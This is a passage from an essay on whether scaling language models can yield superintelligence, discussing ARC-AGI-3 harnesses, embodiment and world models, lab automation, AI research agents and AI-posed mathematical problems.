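*ARC-AGI-3* reports that the leading AI systems all scored below 1 per cent at the benchmark's launch in March 2026. In July, the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reported a score of 30.16 per cent for the Anthropic model of that name. In September, its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's flagship model on the same day, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

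The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the program that shows the model each new screen, sends its chosen action to the game and keeps a record of what has happened. If every cell took up one token, a record of 250 screens would come to about a million tokens, so the system needs a way to select what the model sees. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, so this is the right score to compare with other models. It scored 99.9 per cent with the foundation's Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the record.

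The Next Web titled its September report *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That title fairly describes the last 37 percentage points. The higher score still matters to the argument about scaling, because developers already build agents by combining a model with a harness, the program that surrounds it, and a person who keeps notes during a long experiment is still the one doing the experiment. Even the lower score is remarkable, since no model could reach 1 per cent six months earlier.

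The models may have practised for the new games. The foundation believes that this happened with its two earlier tests, which used puzzles about coloured grids. Developers can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the successful solutions. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' usual code for colours, although the prompt didn't mention it. We can't tell from the scores for the new games how much a model has practised in this way. But the official games are private and differ from one another, so practice would help mainly by teaching a model how to explore an unfamiliar game. That is close to the ability in question, though it might not extend far beyond games.

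### What the experimenter still supplies

In the blicket task, the researchers decide what the learner should find out. ARC-AGI-3 goes further, because the player has to work out the goal. But a designer chose that goal, and the player can tell they got it right when the level ends. Guessing a designer's goal is easier than deciding which question is worth asking.

The experimenter also decides which actions are available. A learner with a blicket detector can put objects on the machine or take them off, and a player in ARC-AGI-3 has a few keys and a pointer. Doctors who see the first few dozen cases of a new disease must first decide for themselves what to measure, and perhaps invent a way of measuring it.

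The list of possible rules is the most important thing the experimenter provides. We could calculate information gain for the blicket detector only because we could count all 32 explanations. Scientists don't have a full list, and the right explanation may be one nobody has thought of. Procedures that choose the best test for deciding between listed hypotheses, including the one that helped GX-Chen's models, can't help if the right explanation isn't on the list. ARC-AGI-3 is harder in this respect because its players get no list, but its designers still built every game from a small set of familiar ideas about objects and motion.

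Tests in these experiments also take little effort and give results immediately, and in most versions the same action always has the same effect. A laboratory test can take weeks, use up the only sample, or fail because a tube was leaking.

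## Does testing ideas require a body?

Laboratory tests require physical action, and a language model has no body. Many critics think this is the decisive difference between language models and people, and say that intelligence must be "embodied". The word covers three claims: that words get their meaning from the senses, that people never write down some of what they know, so nobody could learn it from text, and that new facts about nature come only from physical experiments. Giving a model a camera might address the first claim, and giving it video recordings the second, but neither would let it perform experiments. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, partly separate these claims by listing symbol grounding and embodiment as distinct requirements for human-level AI.

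### Where words get their meaning

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. An adult might just manage it, as people who decipher ancient scripts do, because she already has a first language and knows the world it describes. Someone with no first language would go endlessly from one meaningless string to another. Harnad thought a computer that handles only symbols is in the same position.

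His solution was to connect some words to the senses. The system first forms internal copies of what its senses pick up, which let it tell one horse from another. It then learns which features separate horses from mules and donkeys, and "horse" becomes the name for anything with those features. Once "horse" and "stripes" have meaning, the system can learn what "zebra" means from the sentence "a zebra is a horse with stripes", even if it has never seen one. So only the elementary words need a direct connection to the senses.

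Many current models train on images as well as text and learn visual features that go with the word "horse". Harnad warned that one can't simply attach a camera to a finished symbol system, because picking out the objects is most of the difficulty. But he also suggested neural networks as a natural way to learn the features, which is roughly how these models learn them.

In *Brain in a Vat*, Ma, Zhang and Zhu (2023) offered an experiment in support of the grounding claim. They told one copy of GPT-4 that it was hot today and let it talk to another copy. The two copies were soon doing little but thanking each other, which the researchers compared to Harnad's endless trip round the dictionary. This is weak evidence, because two polite strangers who had to keep discussing the heat would also run out of things to say.

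The grounding problem also counts against superintelligence only if ungrounded words lead to worse answers, because Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance. Harnad built on a thought experiment that doesn't show this. In it, the philosopher John Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese but follows rules for answering questions written in it. Searle assumes that the man's answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, even though he understands none of them.

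### How much does a child see?

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that testing ideas requires a body, because text leaves out most of what we know about the physical world. He left Meta in late 2025. His new company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

His best-known argument is a calculation, which he set out in 2024 in an interview recorded in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. A large model trains on about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes at two bytes each. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through them. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerve carries 20 million bytes a second:

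$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 20{,}000{,}000 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

That is almost 60 times as much as the text. The multiplication is correct, but the figure for the optic nerve looks too high. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded signals from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human eye sends about 10 million bits a second, or 1.25 million bytes. At that rate, the child's two eyes would send a total of 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes, about an eighth of LeCun's figure.

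LeCun has since lowered his estimate. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes a version with about one million bytes a second. By July 2026, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he estimated the child's vision and all the text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes each. The child's data no longer far exceeds the text, so the argument now depends on what the bytes contain.

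Fridman raised this objection in the interview, saying that language is already highly compressed. The sentence "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain" takes fewer than 50 bytes. A child could watch a kettle for an hour, take in several billion bytes, and not learn that fact. But a second of video shows how a wet towel slides off a chair in more detail than anyone would bother to write down.

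According to Le's *Model Distillation* (2025), LeCun answers that video's redundancy is an advantage. A network can learn only from what is predictable, and much of a video is predictable. But too much redundancy is also a problem. Lrytas' *Artėja DI revoliucija* (2026) notes that when a person moves an arm, the rest of the room usually stays the same, so the network learns very little from most of the picture.

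### What people learn about a sense they lack

The forum discussion *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* tests LeCun's comparison by including people who are blind or deafblind. People born blind become lawyers and mathematicians, although they receive none of those 10¹⁴ bytes as children. Speech can't make up the difference, since Frank (2023) estimates that a child hears at most roughly 60 million words by the age of five, which is a few hundred million bytes.

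They also learn a good deal about sight. In a 2021 study, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted adults about colour. The blind adults were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red, but they reasoned about colour much as the sighted adults did. Both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to match in colour more often than two cars, and they gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do. Blind people can't have seen any of this, so they must have worked it out largely from what others told them.

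This counts against the idea that a person needs sight to understand the visible world. It doesn't show that a mind could do without any senses, because a blind child still hears, touches things and moves around. No person has learned only from text, as a text-only model does.

### Learning to predict the physical world

LeCun thinks machine intelligence is possible without a physical body. In 2024 he said that it needs grounding in some reality, which "could be simulated". Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that he told an audience in Paris in September 2026 that language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence. He proposed world models instead, which predict how a situation will change after a particular action.

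Predicting every pixel of a video is hopeless. If we drop a bottle of water, we know that it will fall and perhaps splash, but not where each drop will land. LeCun's design, called a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a simplified description of the scene and leaves out the drops. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a small version that LeCun helped to develop. An encoder turns each video frame into a list of 192 numbers. A second network, the predictor, takes that list and an action and predicts the list for the next frame. Training reduces

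$$\text{loss} = \lVert \hat{z} - z \rVert^2 + \lambda R$$

where z is the list for the actual next frame and ẑ is the prediction. With the first term alone, the encoder could cheat by giving every frame the same list, which would make prediction easy and the lists useless. R is a penalty that prevents this by pushing the numbers towards a bell-shaped spread, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

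The program plans from a picture of the goal. It tries out many sequences of actions in the model, keeps those that end closest to the goal, varies them and tries again. It carries out the first few actions of the best plan, then looks at the result and plans again. In simulation, the program could push a block into position and move a cube with a robot arm. Its prediction error also jumped when an object teleported, but didn't rise significantly when an object changed colour. So it had learned that objects don't vanish and reappear elsewhere. But it can plan only a short way ahead, and it needs recordings in which every action is labelled.

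Meta's larger V-JEPA 2 has controlled real robots. According to TuttoTech's *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026), it trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. In laboratories that were not in its training data, it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. However, it is slow, taking about 16 seconds to plan each action according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), compared with four minutes for a method that generates pixels.

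V-JEPA 2 poses problems for both sides. It trained on about a million hours of video, and only about one hour in 16,000 of its training came from a robot, so a machine can learn most of what it needs for a simple physical task by watching. But a million hours is more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, and the child is far more capable, so a shortage of video can't fully explain the gap between them.

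One possibility is that children control what they see. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) distinguishes learning by observation from learning by action. A system that only watches has trouble telling causes from coincidences, and one that learns only by acting needs an enormous number of attempts. Children switch between the two as needed, whereas engineers usually choose the order in which AI systems use them.

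LeCun's programme is at an early stage. Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»* quotes an AMI co-founder saying the company is still doing research, and the company has announced no products or timetable. Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (2026) reports that LeCun and Randall Balestriero, in a study posted on 29 October 2026, claim that a small model can form a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If the claim holds up, it is a good reason to prefer LeCun's method, but it wouldn't show that language models can't improve with more video.

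### Robots in unfamiliar rooms

Other groups train robots by imitation, using recordings of people guiding a robot or a hand-held gripper. In 2024, Fanqi Lin and colleagues found that robots got better at handling new objects in new rooms roughly as a power law of the number of objects and rooms in the training data. Extra recordings of the same object in the same room soon stopped helping. For two further tasks, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for robots to succeed about 90 per cent of the time with new objects in new places. But each trained network could do only one task.

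In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence introduced π0.5, a robot model that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data. After training in about 100 homes, it did nearly as well in a new home as a model that had trained in that home. In an account of its own product later that year, another company, Generalist AI, said it had trained on 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation and found that performance improved predictably with more data.

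These results suggest that robot skill improves with scale, much as language did, though nobody has nearly as much robot data as there is text on the internet. Runway, a video company, hopes to get round the shortage with Praxis-1, a model it announced in September 2026. The model learns first from ordinary video, and robot developers then train it on their own machines. Germanidis, who runs the company, says in the essay *Runway* that robot data is limited while video is "practically infinite". The company sponsors the newsletter that published the essay.

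Success rates of 80 or 90 per cent are still low for everyday use because errors add up over the steps of a task. A robot that handles each object correctly 80 per cent of the time will clear a table of ten objects without a mistake about one time in nine. In July 2026 LeCun said that there was still no domestic robot that could do what a ten-year-old can.

Bostrom defines superintelligence by cognitive performance, so a system could qualify without manual skill, where robots are a long way behind. A paralysed physicist can still design an experiment and interpret its results if she has access to the measurements. Astronomers have learned what stars are made of without physical contact, by analysing their light.

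### Laboratories run by a model

A model can get measurements by sending instructions to laboratory robots. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a project to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of recipes for the mixture, and software checked that the equipment could make them. Robots then mixed the ingredients and measured how much protein each recipe produced. GPT-5 analysed the results and designed the next batch.

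Over six rounds the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures. OpenAI reported that the best one cut the cost of producing the protein by 40 per cent, from the previous record of $698 a gram to $422. People chose the goal, built the laboratory, loaded and unloaded the chemicals, and improved the procedures. The team demonstrated the saving on only one protein, which glows green and so is easy to measure, and the mixture may not suit other proteins.

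This was a search for better proportions in a known process, which is a favourable case for automation. Robin, a system that the research organisation FutureHouse presented in 2025, had a more open task. It started with a disease, the dry form of age-related macular degeneration, searched the literature, and proposed helping certain cells in the eye to clear away debris. It then suggested drugs that might do this. Technicians tested the drugs on cells, and Robin analysed the data and proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity. In a later round it picked out ripasudil, a drug that doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. People did all the laboratory work, so Robin had no body in any sense, yet its ideas were tested and it revised them. However, the evidence comes from cells in a dish, and only a trial can show whether the drug helps patients.

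Automated experiments can also produce wrong answers quickly. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, ran for 17 days, and its team reported that the robots had made 41 of 58 target compounds. Other chemists re-examined the X-ray data and argued that the software had misidentified many of the products. The robots had mixed and heated the ingredients, but identifying the products took more judgement than the software could provide.

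Laboratory work also depends on skills that people don't write down. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied scientists who were trying to build a new kind of laser. None of them succeeded from published descriptions alone. They had to visit or talk to someone who had already built one. A model that instructs technicians can rely on their skills, but a fully automated laboratory needs someone to turn those skills into procedures for robots.

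### Waiting for the result

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an attempt within a minute, and little is lost when one fails. Tests in biology and engineering take longer because cells have to grow and metal parts have to wear out. The table shows typical times for each test and how many a researcher could run one after another.

| Test | Time for one round | Rounds in ten years |
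|---|---|---|
| Run a program's tests | 1 minute | about 5 million |
| Treat cells and measure the effect | 3 days | about 1,200 |
| Follow mice through their lives | 2 years | 5 |
| Measure five-year survival in patients | 5 years | 2 |

Faster thinking can reduce the number of these rounds needed, but it doesn't shorten any of them. Suppose exactly one of 4,096 compounds kills a certain bacterium. Testing them one at a time could take 4,095 rounds. Instead, the researcher can give each compound a different 12-digit number made of 0s and 1s and prepare 12 mixtures. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. If only mixtures 2, 5 and 11 kill the bacterium, the effective compound's number has 1s in those places and 0s everywhere else. All 12 tests can run at the same time, so the search takes one round.

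The method works only if the compounds don't interfere with one another and the right one is on the list. It also can't combine steps that depend on each other. For instance, nobody can design a drug to block a protein before an experiment has shown that the protein matters.

Old measurements can sometimes replace new ones. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over five decades, and it has since predicted more than 200 million. Simulation is another substitute. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) describes a world model meant to let AI agents learn and plan without real experiments that would be expensive, slow or hard to reverse. Simulation works for situations that resemble the training data, so a simulator trained before a new virus appeared can't show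 how that virus spreads.

New empirical knowledge does require physical tests. Without new measurements, a model of any size couldn't discover whether an untried drug damages the liver unless existing data already implied the answer, and neither could a human scientist. But a model doesn't need its own body to get the tests done, since robots and technicians can already do them on its instructions. The need for physical tests therefore limits the speed of a superintelligence but doesn't prevent one from being built, although how much a slow step holds back everything else is a further question. The limit hardly affects mathematics, but a drug that is supposed to keep patients alive for five years will still need a five-year trial.

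## Can language models pose new problems?

A five-year drug trial answers one question, so it matters a great deal which question is chosen. Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld wrote in *The Evolution of Physics* (1938) that formulating a problem "is often more essential than its solution". They thought that a solution may need only mathematical or experimental skill, while a new question needs imagination. Their example was Galileo, who asked how fast light travels and proposed timing it with lanterns. His method was far too crude to measure the speed, but later physicists succeeded.

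The psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi tried to measure this ability in the 1960s with 31 students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago. Each student entered a studio with two tables, one empty and the other holding 27 objects, such as a velvet hat, a gearshift and a bunch of grapes. He chose some objects, arranged them on the empty table and drew them. Observers recorded how many objects each student handled, how closely he examined them and how unusual his choices were. Art experts then rated the drawings. Students who explored more before drawing scored higher for originality, but the link with craftsmanship was much weaker.

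About seven years later, many of the students had given up art. Those who had explored more in the experiment tended to be the more successful artists, with a correlation of about 0.3. That accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in success, and the sample was a small group of men at one school. Still, the study suggests that finding a problem takes a partly different skill from carrying out the work.

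Problem posing is itself a mixture of abilities, as a case from mathematics makes clear. Cohen (2026), in *Can AI Prompt Us to Ask New Questions?*, recalls a 1967 paper in which Benoît Mandelbrot asked how long the coast of Britain is. The answer depends on the ruler, because a shorter one follows more of the small inlets. Mandelbrot described the effect with the formula

$$L(r) = F\,r^{\,1-D}$$

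where L is the measured length, r is the length of the ruler, F is a constant and D describes how jagged the coast is. For a smooth curve D is 1, and the ruler makes no difference. For the west coast of Britain D is about 1.25, so a ruler a tenth as long gives a length about 1.8 times as great. The length keeps growing as the ruler shrinks, and the coast has no single true length.

The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson had already collected measurements of this kind. Mandelbrot saw that the discrepancy mattered and that length was the wrong thing to measure, so he used D instead. The idea grew into fractal geometry. Posing a problem can therefore involve generating a question, judging that it matters, and noticing that the existing framework has failed. A system might do one of these well and the others badly.

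### Machines for answering

Cohen, a historian, argues that today's chatbots are "answer-machines" that reply to questions people ask. He says much the same of specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which searches an enormous range of protein structures but works within known rules. People also posed the open mathematics problems that AI systems have solved, and many of those problems came from one man, Paul Erdős. Cohen classes all this as what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called normal science, solving puzzles within a framework that a field already accepts.

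He also cites a study in Nature by Qianyue Hao and colleagues, who found that AI tools increase the impact of individual scientists but narrow the range of science as a whole, because work shifts towards the areas with the most data. This narrowing is a real drawback, but the scientists chose those topics, so we can't learn from the study what a model would choose.

Most of Cohen's evidence concerns how companies design their products. A chatbot waits for a prompt because its developers built it to wait, and with a few lines of code they could have it asked every morning what is worth investigating. Cohen himself expects later systems to help by showing researchers unusual items and neglected subjects. His boldest claim is that a model trained only on work published before 1967 would not have been curious about the coast of Britain. He offers no test of that claim, and the rest of his argument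 does not depend on it.

### Ideas on paper and ideas carried out

In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University ran the first large test of research ideas. Forty-nine experts each wrote a proposal on one of seven topics in the study of language models, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. The researchers had a model put every proposal into the same style to hide who had written it. Then 79 experts scored the proposals on a ten-point scale.

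The reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84. They rated the model's ideas slightly lower for feasibility, though that difference could be due to chance. The experts didn't submit their best ideas, since most had thought of theirs on the spot and considered it about average for them. The system generated 4,000 short ideas for each topic, but only about 200 were distinct, so asking it for more would have added little.

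In 2025 the same three researchers had 43 other experts carry out randomly selected proposals, 24 from the model and 19 from experts. Each project took more than 100 hours and ended in a short paper, which 58 new reviewers assessed without knowing where the idea came from. The overall score fell from about 5.4 to 3.4 for the model's ideas and from about 4.6 to 4.0 for the experts' ideas. The novelty score also fell by about a point for the model's ideas but hardly fell for the experts' ideas.

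With 43 projects, the final difference between 4.0 and 3.4 is too small to establish that the experts had better ideas. The difference between the two falls is more convincing. Reviewers can see from a proposal that an idea is unusual, but they often can't see that it won't work. Even the expert reviewers made this mistake, so the study is also evidence that people don't reliably recognise a good question when they read one. The model dates from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of what newer models can do.

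### Six days with somebody else's question

In newer experiments, an agent receives a question and decides how to pursue it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, obtained the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned how the characters, or personas, that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect that the data in a table has changed in kind since a prediction model was first given it. The researchers who submitted the papers wrote out the questions without hinting at promising approaches. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and access to powerful processors.

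The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one fault in the surrounding program. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But the original authors, who reviewed the results as they would a conference submission, gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections.

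The agents had enough ideas but chose badly among them. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with, and one of the papers earned 3 out of 4 for originality. But each agent began with its most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, and dropped it when the test failed. One had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The Chicago art students who explored longest made the most original drawings, whereas these agents stopped exploring early, although their instructions told them to continue.

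A separate copy of the model also warned the agents about problems in their drafts. It reviewed the drafts over about fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human authors raised later, but it listed them among minor complaints, and the agents treated every complaint as equally serious. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they needed to start again. Since the AI reviewer saw only papers that deserved rejection, nobody can tell whether it would have recognised a good one.

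This was a very small study, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers and might have preferred them. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

### When a score replaces judgement

Agents do much better when somebody has already decided how to measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. Each agent, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour and received a score. It kept trying for up to 48 hours.

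The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. A model that rose from 60 to 80 per cent would score 0.5, because it closed half the gap to 100. The agents had three to five tests for each kind of behaviour, and their target was the geometric mean of the scores. For example, the geometric mean of 0.4 and 0.1 is the square root of 0.04, or 0.2. A score of zero on any test would make the mean zero, so a method had to improve behaviour on every test.

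For comparison, 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years supplied 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten behaviours. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison, because the people could not see how their ideas scored and revise them. The agents also had more chances to get a lucky score. Their result for each behaviour was the best of roughly 150 methods, while people had offered about four. If all the methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 2 points, the best of 150 would look about 5 points better than it really was, and the best of four only about 2.

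In another part of the study, Chen and colleagues gave 30 runs a human idea as a starting point and let another 30 choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so on these tasks the agents didn't need a person to tell them where to begin. But when they chose for themselves, they mostly chose the same thing. For the tendency to agree with users, 98 per cent of their methods were variations on one approach already prominent in the literature.

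The researchers got more original proposals by rejecting any that a language model judged too familiar. With this rule, the winning method's novelty score for that behaviour rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. The rule also helped with a second behaviour, power seeking, where the more novel method did much better in a separate set of simulated conversations. But for agreeing with users, the more novel method did worse in those conversations. As in the Stanford experiments, an idea's novelty was a poor predictor of whether it would work.

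The agents in these two studies ran on the same model, so the score probably explains much of the difference in their results. With a score, an agent can see which of its ideas are worth keeping, whereas Kirgis's agents had to judge that for themselves. Ideas were also quick to test. An agent that can test 150 methods doesn't need good judgement about which to try first, but a researcher whose test takes five years does. And somebody had to decide that these ten behaviours mattered and work out how to measure them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents would have nothing to improve if a new kind of failure appeared and no test for it existed yet.

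### Who chose the mathematical problems?

Posing a problem is easier to separate from solving it in mathematics, because mathematicians usually know who first asked a question. Erdős posed hundreds of problems. One of his earliest concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of numbers has a different total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked how small the largest number can be, and conjectured that for a set of n numbers it is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The question is easy to understand, but it occupied mathematicians for most of a century.

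The research organisation Epoch AI turned such questions into a test for AI systems. According to its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026. He wanted problems difficult and interesting enough that a person could publish a solution in a high-level journal. The AI systems had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

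Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets, bringing its total to five. One of the three was the problem about different totals, where it proved Erdős's conjecture false. Two of its four attempts at that problem succeeded, and those two cost $405 and $1,384. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a single release by OpenAI.

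That release, on 6 October, consisted of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, which draws on the New York Times, adds that OpenAI's team assembled the sets of unsolved problems. By these accounts, people chose which problems to pose and which results to publish.

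Many of the answers still need checking. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One argument contained a sign error, and two other papers relied on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company revised 14 more. By late November about 42 per cent of the main results had a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland says in the same article that he expects most of the results to turn out to be correct or repairable, but thinks some unchecked proofs contain errors, perhaps serious ones.

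Even a Lean proof needs a human reader, because the computer can't check whether the code and the paper give the same argument. In September OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen then found that the Lean code didn't match the proof in the paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

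Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, according to Infobae, relaying Scientific American. These questions were very specialised or went against what experts believed, and the mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI didn't respond when the magazine asked, and it hasn't published the prompts, so outsiders can't check. If the mathematicians are right, this would be good evidence that a model can generate research questions that surprise experts.

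### What a good question leads to

Mathematicians value a problem partly because attempts to solve it often produce methods and further questions that matter more than the answer. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published an open letter. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) summarises their warning that companies which use open problems to test models may end lines of inquiry without starting new ones.

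The first response to the Navier–Stokes proof supports them. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says that it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page proof. But OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that an earlier result has already inspired further research. In May, one of the company's models disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI is describing its own work, but the claim is plausible, because a counterexample to a belief that experts have held for decades gives them reason to ask why they were wrong.

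A stricter test is whether mathematicians or scientists have taken up a conjecture that a language model made. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) mentions the clearest example, a formula that GPT-5.2 proposed for gluon amplitudes. Physicists use these amplitudes to calculate what happens when gluons, the carriers of the strong nuclear force, collide. The physicists on the project chose the subject and worked out the simplest cases by hand, and GPT-5.2 guessed the general pattern. An internal OpenAI model later proved the formula, and the physicists verified the proof. Guessing a pattern from a few cases is a normal way to arrive at a conjecture, so GPT-5.2's guess counts as generating one, though within a problem that people had set up.

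Making conjectures doesn't require a language model. In the 1980s the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote a program called Graffiti, which made conjectures about graphs, meaning sets of points with lines joining some of them. It stored many graphs, calculated various quantities for each, and looked for inequalities that held for all of them. One conjecture was that the average distance between points is never greater than the size of the largest set of points with no two joined. In a chain of four points, for example, the six distances are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, with an average of 1.67, and the largest set of unjoined points has two members. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988, and Paul Erdős worked on others from the program.

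Most true inequalities are dull, so Fajtlowicz later added a filter that kept a new conjecture only if, for at least one stored graph, it gave a tighter limit than every conjecture the program already had. This crude test of importance worked well enough for mathematicians to spend time on the results. But Fajtlowicz had chosen which quantities Graffiti could compare, and the program had no way to reject one of them as the wrong thing to measure, as Mandelbrot had rejected length.

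### Inability or the developers' choice?

People set the questions in nearly all these cases, and developers have a practical reason to prefer that. They can tell whether a model is improving by giving it problems with known answers or checkable proofs, while a question the model invents may have no answer. So the fact that models mostly answer questions doesn't show that they can't ask them.

Developers can also train a model to pose problems. In 2025 Andrew Zhao and colleagues published Absolute Zero, a method in which one language model both invents programming puzzles and tries to solve them. The model gets no reward for inventing a puzzle that it always solves or never solves. For any other puzzle, the reward is its failure rate, so if it fails seven attempts out of eight, the reward is 0.875. This supplies the model with challenges at the right level, somewhat as playing against itself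 did for AlphaZero. After this training, the model did slightly better on mathematics and programming tests than comparable models that had practised on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people.

Models already generate questions, and more training of this kind would make them better at it. So a critic can't count this among the abilities that premise 3 says scaling won't supply, at least in the broad sense of scaling. But the reward in Absolute Zero measures how hard a puzzle is, and a hard puzzle isn't necessarily interesting.

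Judging importance is a harder case. Kirgis's agents were free to change direction and had plenty of budget left, but they stayed with weak ideas, which looks more like inability than restriction. Training might correct this, as it corrected models' tendency not to look for evidence against their own guesses, but it is hard to decide what to reward. Epoch AI calls Bloom's choice of 68 problems highly subjective, and Bloom once said of a similar list that every mathematician would wonder why some of the problems were on it. Developers could train a model on experts' opinions of which questions matter, but the model would then be summarising human judgement, which is what critics complain of. They could instead reward questions for what they lead to, but it may take decades to find out whether a question was good.

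There is much less evidence on whether language models can notice that a framework has failed. In Kuhn's account, scientists notice this after they have run into the same anomalies repeatedly over years and can no longer explain them away. The agents that Kirgis and Chen studied worked for days, and Chen's began each new attempt in a fresh session, with notes on what they had already tried. Neither study gave the agents the kind of experience that, if Kuhn is right, leads to new frameworks.

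## Could a model trained on old texts have reached a later theory?

New frameworks appear too rarely for us to wait and see whether a language model proposes the next one, but we can ask what a model would have made of the evidence before a past one appeared. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, consider a model trained on the texts of 1633, the year the Inquisition tried Galileo for defending the view that the earth moves round the sun. They expect that the model would have sided against him, because most of those texts put the earth at the centre.

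Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who study management, draw a general argument from such cases. They argue that AI learns from past data and rates a claim as likely only to the extent that the data supports it, while people can believe things that the data doesn't yet support. They call this a "data-belief asymmetry". Such a belief gives someone a reason to run experiments that nobody else would, and those experiments can produce the missing data.

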